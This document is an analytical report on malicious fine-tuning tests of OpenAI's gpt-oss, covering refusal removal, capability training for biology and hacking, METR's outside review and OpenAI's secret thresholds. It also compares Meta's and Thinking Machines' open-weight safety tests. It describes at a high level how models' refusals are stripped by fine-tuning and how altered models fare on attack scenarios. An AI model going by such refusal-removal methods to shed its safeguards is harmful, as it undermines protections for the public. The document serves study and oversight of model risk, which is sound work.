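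Much of gpt-oss's advantage on the other tests probably came from its browser, which the other models were not given. With refusals removed and no browser, it trailed the best other open model by 14 points on the long-form questions, eight on tacit knowledge and one on ProtocolQA. It still led by five points on TroubleshootingBench, so the browser does not explain its advantage there. OpenAI also relied on practical troubleshooting more than any other skill when it judged that gpt-oss was below High. gpt-oss was still far from expert level at troubleshooting, and its lead amounted to about four questions, but this is where the release added most to what open models could already do.

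The two documents also use different comparisons to support the claim that existing models were nearly as good. The model card compares other open models, as released, with the altered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compare them with the released gpt-oss without a browser, because that most closely matches how they ran the other models. Their comparison is fairer to gpt-oss as a product, but only the model card's includes an attacker's version.

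The comparison also depended on timing. When the work began, OpenAI was mainly comparing gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, but Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through. Against DeepSeek alone, the altered gpt-oss would have led by seven points on both tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI says the two newer models raised open models to a level that gpt-oss did not significantly exceed. They were released too late for SecureBio's analysis, so this part of the claim depends on OpenAI's own tests.

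### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, OpenAI used only o3 for comparison. It did not measure human performance, though Wallace and colleagues expect a professional could break into all five test networks and solve most of the capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12, the share of challenges a model would solve at least once in 12 tries.

On the professional challenges, the capability-trained version scored three percentage points below o3 and slightly above the unaltered version, though the difference between the two versions was within the margin of error. OpenAI did not report the capability-trained version's scores on the easier challenges because it had trained the model on them. The unaltered gpt-oss came second to o3 on the college-level set.

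Without help, every model scored zero on the five emulated networks. The hardest network was an online shop, where the model had to move between several machines by exploiting an unprotected server, a database flaw and leaked passwords. In one of the easier scenarios, the model had to exploit a badly written web server to get cloud credentials, then use them to reach another machine. OpenAI notes that this task needs little reasoning or planning, yet o3 and all versions of gpt-oss failed it.

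Every model scored zero, which shows that none of them could reliably run a whole attack, but not whether malicious fine-tuning brought gpt-oss any closer to doing so. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each test, and 30 failures in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to almost 10% per attempt. If the five networks were equally hard and each had 30 trials, the 150 failures together would lower that limit to about 2%.

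OpenAI also tried giving the models a rough plan of the attack as a hint. According to the model card, no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints", but Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero unless they had hints, which implies that some then succeeded. The two OpenAI documents report results for slightly different checkpoints of gpt-oss, which may explain why they differ. The discrepancy matters because a skilled attacker could write such a plan, and a model that succeeds with one could save the attacker work even if it cannot automate an attack from start to finish.

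#### Why training helped so little

Removing refusals and adding a browser produced most of the improvement in biology but helped little in cybersecurity. gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and even after OpenAI trained it to solve challenges with a browser, it did not try to browse in 74% of cases. It found information that helped it progress by browsing in only 4%. OpenAI calculated these percentages by having a model classify the attempts.

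Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the model's weaknesses as a general agent, meaning a system that works through a long task by itself. It misjudged how long its tools would run, spent time on slow commands and mishandled tool output. It also dropped promising approaches too early, or gave up and guessed the flag. On the networks, it made too little use of the hints. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on agent tasks, so the researchers were not surprised that a few hundred more puzzles changed little.

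If this diagnosis is right, the model was limited more by poor persistence and organisation than by gaps in its hacking knowledge. An attacker might be able to compensate for some of that weakness with better software around the model, such as a program that tracks time and unfinished approaches. OpenAI's own simple additions produced small gains, but those results don't show how much a more elaborate system could achieve.

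### What 367 attempts would mean

To see how much repeated attempts could help an attacker, Wallace and colleagues plotted the share of professional challenges that gpt-oss solved against the number of attempts, then extended the curve. They estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them.

A simple calculation gives a sense of what this means. Suppose every challenge has the same chance p of success on each try, and that the tries are independent. The share solved after 367 tries is then 1 − (1 − p)^367. Setting this equal to 0.75 gives

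p = 1 − 0.25^(1/367) ≈ 0.0038,

or about 0.4%. At that rate, a single try at each challenge would solve about one in 265, and 12 tries would solve about 4% of the set.

In practice, some challenges are much easier than others. Suppose the model has a 50% chance per try on a fifth of the challenges and a 0.32% chance on the rest. It would still reach 75% after 367 tries, but it would average about 10% on a single try and would have solved about 23% of the set after 12. Almost all the remaining attempts would be on the hard challenges.

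More generally, when challenges vary in difficulty, the average single-try score has to be above 0.4% for the model to reach 75% in 367 tries, because solving an easy challenge repeatedly counts only once toward the 75%. A single-try score well above 0.4% would mean that most of the 367 tries were needed only for the hardest challenges. The 367 figure does not measure the typical effort needed to solve one challenge.

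The curve that Wallace and colleagues fitted makes some allowance for this. In their formula, the share solved after k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α reflects how closely the attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is below 1, each further attempt helps less than independence would predict, as happens when the model keeps making the same mistake. The authors call the estimate naive. It extends a curve from a small number of attempts to several hundred, and the data cannot confirm that the curve keeps its shape that far out.

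Needing 367 attempts would hinder an attacker more on some targets than on others. The authors think a well-resourced attacker might manage that many in private, for example when searching open-source code for vulnerabilities. On a live system, hundreds of failed attacks would probably alert the defenders. An attacker who doesn't care which target they break into also wouldn't need to solve 75% of the challenges, and could concentrate on the ones that take few attempts.

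### Limits the authors acknowledge

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached gpt-oss's full capabilities because they used small training sets and basic tools and did no further pretraining. The other methods they tried and the comparison with o4-mini only partly address this concern. They add that more specialised hacking software, or several models working together, might have raised the scores.

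The results are also noisy. The paper warns that margins of error on some tests are several points wide, particularly in cybersecurity. By a rough calculation, a score of about 26% on TroubleshootingBench's 52 questions has a standard error of six points from the choice of questions alone. Comparisons between models are more precise because all the models answered the same questions, but most of the one- or two-point differences in the tables still mean little. The paper calls its cybersecurity margins 95% intervals, but according to a footnote they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they cover only 90% and are narrower than the label implies.

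The ranking also depends on the choice of tests. gpt-oss looked weaker than Qwen3 on threat questions and stronger on troubleshooting, so a different mix could change which model seemed most dangerous. The unequal treatment of the other open models adds to the uncertainty. Most of the differences in setup favoured gpt-oss, according to the paper, so a model that still scored higher probably was more capable. That offers some reassurance about the long-form questions, where two other models scored higher, but not about the protocol tests, where gpt-oss was ahead.

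Finally, test scores leave out other things that affect a model's usefulness to an attacker, such as how easy it is to retrain and how often it makes things up. OpenAI's model card reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b without a browser answered 78% wrongly and 17% correctly, compared with 75% and 23% for o4-mini. A novice following laboratory instructions might not recognise such errors. But these results are for the released model answering from memory, and the altered versions could look facts up.

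### What OpenAI claimed on this evidence

OpenAI's release claim has several parts, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The first is that the default gpt-oss-120b does not reach OpenAI's indicative thresholds in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI bases this part on tests of the model as released. The self-improvement tests included fixing real software problems, reproducing OpenAI engineers' code changes and replicating published AI research. OpenAI found that the model did no better on these tests than its existing models.

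OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that, even after robust fine-tuning, the model "did not reach High capability in Biological and Chemical Risk or Cyber risk". The gap between the model and human experts on the two protocol tests and the comparison with o3 support this conclusion for biology. None of the reported results test chemical risk. In cybersecurity, the best evidence is the model's failure on all five networks, which were simpler than the real targets that OpenAI's threshold describes. The professional challenges add some support, though none tested whether the model could find unknown flaws in real software.

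Wallace and colleagues do not aim to settle the risk level of gpt-oss, which OpenAI determines from test results, threat models, safeguards and other considerations. OpenAI has not published the scores at which it would have rated the model High, so outsiders can check how gpt-oss compared with the experts and with o3, but not how close it came to a High rating.

The last part of the claim is about marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities but does not substantially advance the frontier" of open models. The results directly support the first half, since the altered gpt-oss had the highest average of the open models. The second half is a judgement about the size of the advance. It is easy to defend for threat questions and tacit knowledge, where another model was ahead or close behind, but harder for TroubleshootingBench. The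 model card makes the stronger statement that, on most of the tests, an existing model "comes near to matching" the altered gpt-oss. This is clearly true of two of the four tests in the first table, and true of most only if a gap of 4.4 points on ProtocolQA counts as near.

The conclusion in the conference version, that the net new harm from the release is limited, extends beyond biology. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with other open models in cybersecurity, so the conclusion for that domain has to rest on the model's low absolute capability and the finding that fine-tuning barely improved it.

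Even in biology, Wallace and colleagues caution against relying on marginal risk alone. A series of open models, each only slightly more capable than the last, could still reach High or Critical capability. They expect that even small open models may eventually reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

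## What outside reviewers of the gpt-oss tests could check

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on its malicious fine-tuning experiment: METR, SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has co-written several papers on AI agents that exploit software vulnerabilities. The reviewers could check whether the experiment was well designed, and OpenAI changed parts of it in response to their comments. They had less chance to check the results, and OpenAI did not tell METR what results would have led it to rate the model High.

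### What the reviewers saw

According to METR, the reviewers received an early draft of the paper with preliminary results from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. OpenAI also gave them a detailed description of the training data and tasks, along with transcripts of the fine-tuned model taking the tests. A reviewer can see from the transcripts whether the model failed because it lacked the knowledge, refused or mishandled its tools, which a score alone doesn't show. OpenAI says it also held a one-hour session in which reviewers could question the paper's authors.

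None of the test results in this first batch came from gpt-oss. METR based its recommendations on the o4-mini material and later judged the outcome from the published paper and OpenAI's explanations of which recommendations it had adopted.

OpenAI's model card says the reviewers' task was to "independently review and validate" the method. METR calls its work a methodology review, a term it takes from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include OpenAI. A methodology reviewer reads the plan and asks whether it would bring out the model's full capabilities, whereas replicating a result means training the model again, or at least rerunning the tests, to see whether the same numbers come out. A methodology review can reveal a missing test or weak training data, but it is less likely to reveal a grading error or a training run that stopped too early.

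The Forum also describes robustness assessments, in which outsiders test a model with methods they choose. SecureBio, which commented on the method, did some work of this kind when it tested an altered gpt-oss. The biology results therefore have some outside support, but OpenAI reports no outside test of the version it trained for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* gives several reasons for using outside assessors, including validating safety claims and guarding against blind spots. METR's review was much better suited to finding blind spots than to validating safety claims.

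### The terms of METR's review

OpenAI would consider a reviewer's recommendation only if it concerned better elicitation or additional tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and was feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. That is long enough for another training run or a new set of questions, but probably too short for much further pretraining or for a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help.

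METR sent its recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and to the Safety Advisory Group, which later judged gpt-oss to be below High. METR therefore contributed to the release decision, but it did not endorse that decision or assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing its weights.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could publish its account only after OpenAI had reviewed and approved it. The account came out on 23 October 2025, 11 weeks after gpt-oss was released. Until then, the public had only OpenAI's description of METR's recommendations.

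### Six urgent recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. The table combines its account of the responses with OpenAI's.

| What METR asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| More robustness checks on ProtocolQA | Corrected a version that had inflated scores and reran all the models; checked that the model never refused; added TroubleshootingBench |
| Biology training data more like ProtocolQA | Had o3 insert errors into protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them |
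| Plots showing how biology and cybersecurity scores change with more computing at test time | Published plots for one biology test and for capture-the-flag challenges |
| A clear account of the compute, skill and data that low-resource actors would have | Defined the assumed attacker in the paper |
| Refusal rates before and after training, with refusals separated from lack of ability | Reported scores for a version with only its refusals removed, and explained how it trained that version |
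| Clear criteria for rating a model High, with a justification for including ProtocolQA | Described a holistic process; said ProtocolQA measures error detection that its other tests miss |

METR considers the first five requests implemented and the last partially addressed, but some responses were narrower than what was asked. The biology plots cover only repeated voting on multiple-choice questions, not ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench, the two short-answer tests that OpenAI's case depends on most.

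OpenAI also describes the second change oddly. In the model card, it writes that it tried the new training data "to confirm no harmful uplift", but a worst-case experiment is supposed to look for uplift. Wallace and colleagues explain the change better, as an attempt to improve the skill on which the model was furthest behind experts.

One recommendation, which OpenAI does not attribute to a particular reviewer, was to verify that the fine-tuning worked as well as it could. OpenAI consulted its own researchers about the best settings and changed its settings where necessary. An outsider would have had trouble checking this. Casper and colleagues note that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, number of steps and training algorithm, and that researchers have built few shared tools for testing altered models. They also list ways to tamper with a model without fine-tuning,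 such as pruning or directly editing its weights. METR and OpenAI describe no recommendations to test these methods.

### Why ProtocolQA mattered so much

METR concentrated on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests on which o3, a model close to the High threshold, had not beaten the expert baseline. A model that also beat the experts on ProtocolQA would have beaten them on all four tests, and OpenAI could not easily have cited the tests as evidence that the model was below High. A flaw in ProtocolQA could therefore have affected the rating.

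On the tacit knowledge test, o3 beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the experts' consensus. It therefore passed three of the four tests by the looser standard, but only two by the stricter one.

One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, arguing that it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined because the test gave "a unique safety signal" and removing it would have left a major gap. It also considered broader changes to its criteria out of scope for this release.

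OpenAI's decision to keep ProtocolQA mattered because the altered gpt-oss model scored above at least one human baseline on each of the other three older tests. Without ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench would have been the only biology test on which the model scored below every expert baseline, and OpenAI lists that test among its responses to the review. OpenAI had a reasonable case for keeping ProtocolQA, since it tests a skill that the others covered poorly. But the reviewer's concern also has some merit, because a model that fails to repair a published protocol might still give a novice useful help in other ways.

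### The unpublished thresholds

METR asked what a model would have to do to be rated High, such as which expert baselines it would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process, in which test results are only one consideration. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for the biological and chemical category. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

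In the model card, OpenAI lists this request as implemented and says that it clarified its criteria and kept ProtocolQA as a required component of the assessment. That could mean that OpenAI must always run the test, in which case a model that failed it could still be rated High, or that a model must pass it to be rated High.

Pre-registration means writing down how to interpret a result before seeing it, so that nobody can move the threshold afterwards to get the answer they want. OpenAI may well have done this, but outsiders benefit only if they can see what the company wrote and when.

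OpenAI's holistic approach follows its *Preparedness Framework*, which allows it to consider a test's reliability as well as the model's score. The trouble with ProtocolQA is a good argument for this, since a company that mechanically applied a fixed threshold could have rated a model High because of a faulty test. Still, OpenAI could publish its thresholds and explain any departure from them.

Given the scores in the paper, whether the altered gpt-oss counts as High depends on the rule for turning scores into a rating. If a model has to beat the experts on every biology test, the altered gpt-oss was below High. If it only has to beat some human baseline on most of them, both the altered gpt-oss and o3 were High. OpenAI rated neither of them High, so if it was consistent, its rule must be stricter than the second one, but outsiders can't tell how much stricter.

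METR would ideally like developers to publish defined thresholds and keep them the same across models. It accepts that this can be hard when a developer adds new tests, as OpenAI did here. As a compromise, it suggests that developers share updated thresholds with the public or with outside reviewers before running the evaluations that use them. METR was already bound by a nondisclosure agreement, so OpenAI could have shown it the thresholds without making them public. Even so, METR's task was only to check whether OpenAI's justification was clear, not whether it was valid.

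METR made only one material edit after OpenAI reviewed its account, and it also concerned the thresholds. In discussing OpenAI's response about them, METR had mentioned differences between the early draft and the published paper. OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because it considers unpublished drafts confidential. METR says the edit did not change its conclusions, but readers cannot find out what the draft contained.

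### How many recommendations OpenAI adopted

OpenAI reports that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers labelled high-urgency. METR says OpenAI indicated that it had incorporated nine of METR's 17, but METR's own table gives a total of eight:

| Type of recommendation | METR made | OpenAI implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
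| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

The recommendation missing from METR's total is probably the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI counts as implemented but METR calls partially addressed.

The overall figures are harder to reconcile. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made only five between them. But OpenAI counts 12 high-urgency recommendations and METR marked six, which leaves six for the other two reviewers, one more than they made. The figures can all be correct if reviewers made some of the same suggestions and rated their urgency differently, or if OpenAI split METR's requests into smaller items.

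According to METR's table, OpenAI adopted most of METR's ideas for getting better performance from the model but only two of its six proposals for additional tests. OpenAI has publicly explained why it declined the three high-urgency recommendations, but not why it didn't act on the other eight.

The high-urgency recommendations that OpenAI declined included dropping ProtocolQA and using best-of-N sampling in all the evaluations. In best-of-N sampling, a model produces several answers and the tester, or another model, picks the best. OpenAI tried a version of this in cybersecurity and expected little benefit from repeating it everywhere. But Wallace and colleagues list best-of-N among the limitations of their study, as something that could have raised performance. Whether it would have done so on the biology tests with written answers is still unknown.

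The third idea OpenAI declined was to measure what open and closed models could do together. An attacker might use a stronger closed model for every question it will answer, then turn to gpt-oss for the rest. OpenAI replied that closed models already answer most of its biology questions because they are harmless, so the test would show little about how well an open model handles the malicious tasks that closed models refuse. That is a fair description of the tests, but it also means that most of them can't measure this kind of marginal risk. OpenAI could still have tried the idea on the long-form threat questions, which closed models do refuse.

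### The start-up scenario

In a footnote, METR discusses a risk it was not asked to examine. For example, a biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss, make it better at dangerous tasks without meaning to, and publish the new weights.

The attacker in OpenAI's experiment has to supply the money, machine-learning skill, biological data and harmful intent, while in METR's example these come from different people. The start-up has a legitimate reason to spend heavily on training. It may also have records of its own failed experiments, which would probably be better for training a model to troubleshoot than errors generated by o3. A person who wants to misuse the resulting model only has to download it. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows companies to modify and redistribute it.

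METR does not estimate how likely this is. OpenAI's results apply to that case only to the extent that the company's short biology training resembles what a specialist firm would do with a larger budget and better data.

### Peer review and public reaction

The paper by Wallace and colleagues also passed peer review at ICLR 2026. In its retrospective on that year's process, ICLR reports accepting 5,355 papers, which was 27.4% of all valid submissions, including withdrawn ones, and 38.9% of the 13,763 on which it made a decision. Those 13,763 averaged about five and a half reviews each. The retrospective also mentions a security incident and problems caused by the use of language models in submissions and reviews.

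The paper's acceptance at a conference suggests that other machine learning researchers found the method worth publishing, but it is much weaker evidence that the scores are right. Referees normally assess what a paper reports without rerunning its experiments, and outsiders could not have repeated this paper's exactly.

Public commentators mostly approved of the testing, even when they disagreed about the release. Zvi Mowshowitz collected several reactions in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, credited the company with doing some fine-tuning, getting useful outside feedback and disclosing which recommendations it had adopted, though he did not always understand its reasons for declining the others. He also said that OpenAI had once committed to testing all its frontier models this rigorously, had not done so, and had quietly removed the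 commitment a few weeks after he pointed this out. David Manheim, who opposes publishing the weights of frontier models, thought OpenAI had handled the release about as responsibly as possible, but called that "a very low bar".

Mowshowitz considers fine-tuning a mandatory part of safety testing for open models. He also approved of OpenAI's rule that a fine-tuned model should neither reach High nor substantially advance what open models can do, as long as a bad result would really have stopped the release. Outsiders cannot check that condition while the thresholds are secret.

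Mowshowitz was less convinced that gpt-oss met the second part of the rule. One of the biology results looked like a potentially substantial jump over existing open models. gpt-oss is also cheaper to run than its rivals because it uses about 5 billion of its weights for each token, compared with 22 billion for the Qwen model that Mowshowitz assumes OpenAI tested. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the lower cost would matter to someone with malicious aims.

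Mowshowitz nevertheless called the release a huge mistake, mainly because other companies, particularly in China, could train their own models on gpt-oss's outputs, including the reasoning it writes before answering, and so catch up with American developers faster. The tests did not address this risk.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, came to the opposite view of the release. By Mowshowitz's account, Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology evaluations and thought that publishing the model made people safer on balance. Greenblatt still informally estimated a chance of about 25% that gpt-oss-120b would in hindsight count as High.

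## What other open-weight releases tested and claimed

Based on what the companies have published, OpenAI tested gpt-oss much more thoroughly than Meta tested its Code World Model or the American AI company Thinking Machines tested its two Inkling models. Meta released Code World Model in September 2025 and tested only the released version. Thinking Machines tested the Inkling models with and without refusals before releasing them in July 2026, but it does not describe training them to improve their dangerous skills. Meta and Thinking Machines both concluded that their models added little to the risk from open models people could already download.

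Song, Ney and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, give detailed scores for Meta's model. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the Inkling tests and their outcome but gives no scores for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of content classifiers fine-tuned from gpt-oss, and covers their safety in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

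| | gpt-oss | Code World Model | gpt-oss-safeguard | Inkling and Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 5 August 2025 | 24 September 2025 | 29 October 2025 | 15 and 30 July 2026 |
| Versions tested for dangerous capabilities | As released, refusal-removed and capability-trained (larger model only) | As released | No new tests | As released and refusal-removed |
| Assumed attacker | Skilled team with a seven-figure computing budget | Not an expert in developing language models | As for gpt-oss | Someone who can remove refusals; no skill level or budget given |
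| Tools | Web browser; terminal with security software | Bash and Python; paper search and DNA software for two biology tasks | No new tests | Not specified |
| Comparators | o3, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick | No new tests | Existing open-weight models, without names |
| Outside involvement | Three reviewers of the method; SecureBio tested an altered version | Outside experts helped write two biology tests | None described | Four testing organisations |
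| Published scores | Most results for each version | Results for each test | Ordinary safety tests | General ability and refusals |
| Wording of the conclusion | Altered model "did not reach High capability" | No "additional frontier risks beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem" | Earlier worst-case work "cross applies" | "not likely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose" |

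### Meta's assumption about the attacker

Code World Model is a 32-billion-parameter model for writing code and reasoning about what the code does. Meta announced the weights in *CWM* (2025) on 24 September 2025, about seven weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, and published the safety report the same day. The arXiv copy of that report, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), is dated 11 May 2026, but the testing was done in 2025. The references in that copy include web pages last visited on 18 September 2025.

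Song and colleagues assume that "a potential malicious user is not an expert in large language model development", so they leave out malicious fine-tuning. They do cite OpenAI's work on gpt-oss and call fine-tuning a valuable direction.

Many potential misusers lack this expertise, but they could download a version that someone else has altered. Song and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Dmitrii Volkov on removing Llama 3's safety training "in minutes", which suggests that this step is not a major obstacle.

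The assumption also fits poorly with one of the threats Meta was testing for. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, its counterpart to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, describes two catastrophic outcomes involving chemical and biological weapons. In one, people with low or moderate skill gain access to medium-impact weapons. In the other, highly skilled actors gain access to high-impact biological weapons. A group of expert biologists may know little about language models, but it could recruit someone who understands them.

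Within these limits, Meta made some effort to get the released model's best performance. It allowed very long answers and tried six system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a question. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.3% depending on the system prompt, and the model did best with no system prompt. For hacking tasks, Meta gave each model ten attempts of up to 15 minutes. Song and colleagues acknowledge that better tools than Bash and Python might have produced higher scores.

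### How Code World Model compared

The table shows the main results. Scores are percentages unless the row gives a count.

| Test | Code World Model | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge (WMDP) | 63.6 | 61.4 | 69.0 | 70.5 |
| Cybench hacking challenges solved, of 40 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Exploits of compiled programs, of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
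| Hack The Box machines compromised, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hack The Box steps completed, average | 41.0 | 41.9 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | 78.1 | 86.3 | 83.2 | 86.4 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | 64.6 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 76.5 |
| Molecular biology (SecureBio) | 32.7 | 47.4 | 38.5 | 41.8 |
| Human pathogens (SecureBio) | 31.2 | 48.1 | 33.2 | 39.4 |
| Virology, text-only questions | 23.8 | 40.7 | 25.7 | 27.3 |
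| Errors in laboratory protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 17.7 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| Meta's biology knowledge test, single answer | 69.5 | 76.5 | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| Meta's biology protocol test | 43.6 | 50.3 | 51.0 | 46.0 |

Song and colleagues conclude that Code World Model performs at or below the level of the other models, though it beat two of them at finding errors in protocols and solved three more Cybench challenges than Llama 4 Maverick. But gpt-oss-120b outscored it on every biology and chemistry test in the table, so an attacker would not have needed to switch between models to get better results there.

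The Hack The Box machines are targets that users practice breaking into. Meta told the models what kinds of vulnerability the machines had and which steps to complete. If a model failed a step, Meta gave it the answer and let it try the next one. Even with this help, no model fully compromised a machine. OpenAI similarly found that no model could attack its emulated networks unaided.

The model scored about as well as human experts. It got 32.7% on molecular biology and 31.2% on human pathogens, against expert baselines of 33% and 31%. On the virology questions it scored 23.8%, while experts average 22% on the full test. These scores would be weak evidence that the model lacks expert-level knowledge. Meta instead relied on the fact that other open models scored as high or higher.

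Meta also used the comparison to rate Code World Model a "moderate" risk under its own framework. This inference is valid only if the models used for comparison pose no more than a moderate risk. OpenAI's worst-case tests offer some support for that assumption, because OpenAI judged that gpt-oss stayed below High even after malicious fine-tuning. But Meta had no evidence that Code World Model would remain weaker than gpt-oss if both were fine-tuned.

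Meta's results also provide an outside check on two of OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss. Meta ran the released model without a browser and got 48.1% on human pathogens and 47.4% on molecular biology. Wallace and colleagues had reported 48.7% and 47.9% for the version with refusals removed. The close match suggests that refusals hardly affected these tests, and that OpenAI's figures for them don't depend on an unusual setup.

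### Would fine-tuning have changed Meta's result?

Removing refusals would probably have changed the biology scores very little. Code World Model refused none of the biology or chemistry questions for which Meta reports refusal rates, and 0.12% of the cybersecurity knowledge questions. gpt-oss refused more often, declining up to 3.75% of questions on one form of Meta's biology knowledge test. Removing refusals from both models might therefore have made Code World Model look slightly weaker relative to gpt-oss.

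It could have mattered more for hacking. Models sometimes described in general terms how to solve a challenge instead of trying to solve it, which Song and colleagues think may be an effect of safety training. They suspect these "soft refusals" are part of the reason gpt-oss solved none of the hard Cybench challenges, and they say a more comprehensive evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning.

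The effect of capability training is harder to predict. It added little to gpt-oss's biology scores, but a specialised coding model might gain more from it. Code World Model would have to gain almost 15 points on molecular biology, and 17 each on human pathogens and virology, to match gpt-oss as released, so an attacker interested in biology would do better to start with gpt-oss.

In cybersecurity, the gap was much smaller, at one challenge out of 40 on Cybench and one out of 12 on compiled programs. Meta had also trained Code World Model extensively on code execution and software engineering tasks. That could make it a good starting point for further training in hacking, or it might, like gpt-oss, gain little from further training. Meta's tests don't distinguish between these possibilities, so leaving out fine-tuning weakens its conclusion about cybersecurity more than the one about biology.

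Song and colleagues write that Meta intends to explore fine-tuning in future evaluations of open models. In the cybersecurity section, they also say they plan to include the results in future reports.

On 10 August 2026, Meta released another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and said it would launch more soon, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) describes it as a lightweight model that can run on a personal computer. Such a model should be relatively cheap to retrain, which makes the promised tests more relevant. Chan's article covers Mark Zuckerberg's policy arguments but not the model's safety tests, so it does not show whether Meta kept its promise.

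### OpenAI's later open weights

OpenAI did not repeat malicious fine-tuning for gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that decide whether text breaks a given content policy. OpenAI had trained them without additional biology or cybersecurity data, and reasoned that the earlier worst-case estimate therefore still applied.

This is a good reason to think the release added little risk. An attacker could already download gpt-oss, and the new models are unlikely to be better starting points. On a general knowledge test in 14 languages, the larger safeguard model averaged 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 81.3% for gpt-oss-120b. But the argument only applies the old estimate to a new model, so it doesn't account for better fine-tuning methods or data that attackers may have obtained since August 2025.

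The argument for the smaller safeguard model is also less direct. OpenAI made it from gpt-oss-20b and had never built a worst-case version of that model, so the estimate applies only if the 20b model is no more dangerous than the 120b model after similar training. That is likely, because the 20b model is less capable in general.

OpenAI tested how the safeguard models behave as ordinary chatbots, although it doesn't recommend using them that way. On its harder set of conversations, the 120b model's share of answers that were not unsafe fell after the safeguard training from 95.0% to 86.4% for conversations about the intent to self-harm, and from 83.2% to 76.7% for threatening harassment. The share rose from 88.8% to 92.5% for personal data. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can therefore weaken some safeguards, even when the developer does it.

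OpenAI released another open-weight model, Privacy Filter, in April 2026, which finds personal information in text so that people can remove it. It has 1.5 billion weights and labels words as parts of names, addresses and so on, instead of generating text (OpenAI, 2026). The table of contents in its model card lists no tests of dangerous capabilities. Such tests would make little sense for the released model, which can only assign labels. An attacker could try to turn it back into a text generator, but much larger open models already generate text.

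### What Thinking Machines did to Inkling

Inkling is much larger than gpt-oss. It has 975 billion weights, uses 41 billion of them for each token, and accepts text, images and audio. Inkling-Small has 276 billion weights and uses 12 billion per token.

Thinking Machines is well placed to run a worst-case test because it operates Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models. Its post cites Wallace and colleagues on how fine-tuning can reveal the true limits of a model's dangerous capabilities. The post calls the company's experiment a fine-tuning study to bring out "worst-case capabilities", but the work it describes is narrower.

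Thinking Machines removed refusals from versions of both models, then ran those versions on its tests of cybersecurity and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company mentions no extra training in biology or hacking, but it did alter both models, whereas OpenAI altered only the larger gpt-oss model.

The company reports that the altered copies provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. It does not publish their scores or say how it trained them, how much compute it used or how often they still refused. It also gives no budget or skill level for an attacker.

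The missing refusal rate makes the result harder to interpret. Thinking Machines writes that removing refusals did not reveal substantially greater capability, whereas gpt-oss's score on OpenAI's long-form threat questions rose sharply once it stopped refusing. This difference could mean that Thinking Machines used mostly harmless-looking questions, which Inkling would answer anyway, or that Inkling already answered many of the harmful ones. The fine-tuning could also have left some refusals in place or damaged Inkling's abilities. OpenAI checked for both problems and published the results.

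It is also unclear how much training would have increased Inkling's capabilities. If Inkling responded as gpt-oss did, Thinking Machines may have missed only a small increase. But Inkling is a different and newer model, and the gpt-oss results cannot show how well it would learn from specialised data.

#### The four outside testers

Four organisations tested Inkling before its release, but only one of them worked on weapons and hacking:

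- FAR.AI tried to elicit dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Scale AI looked for ways to make the model break Thinking Machines' rules on general misuse.
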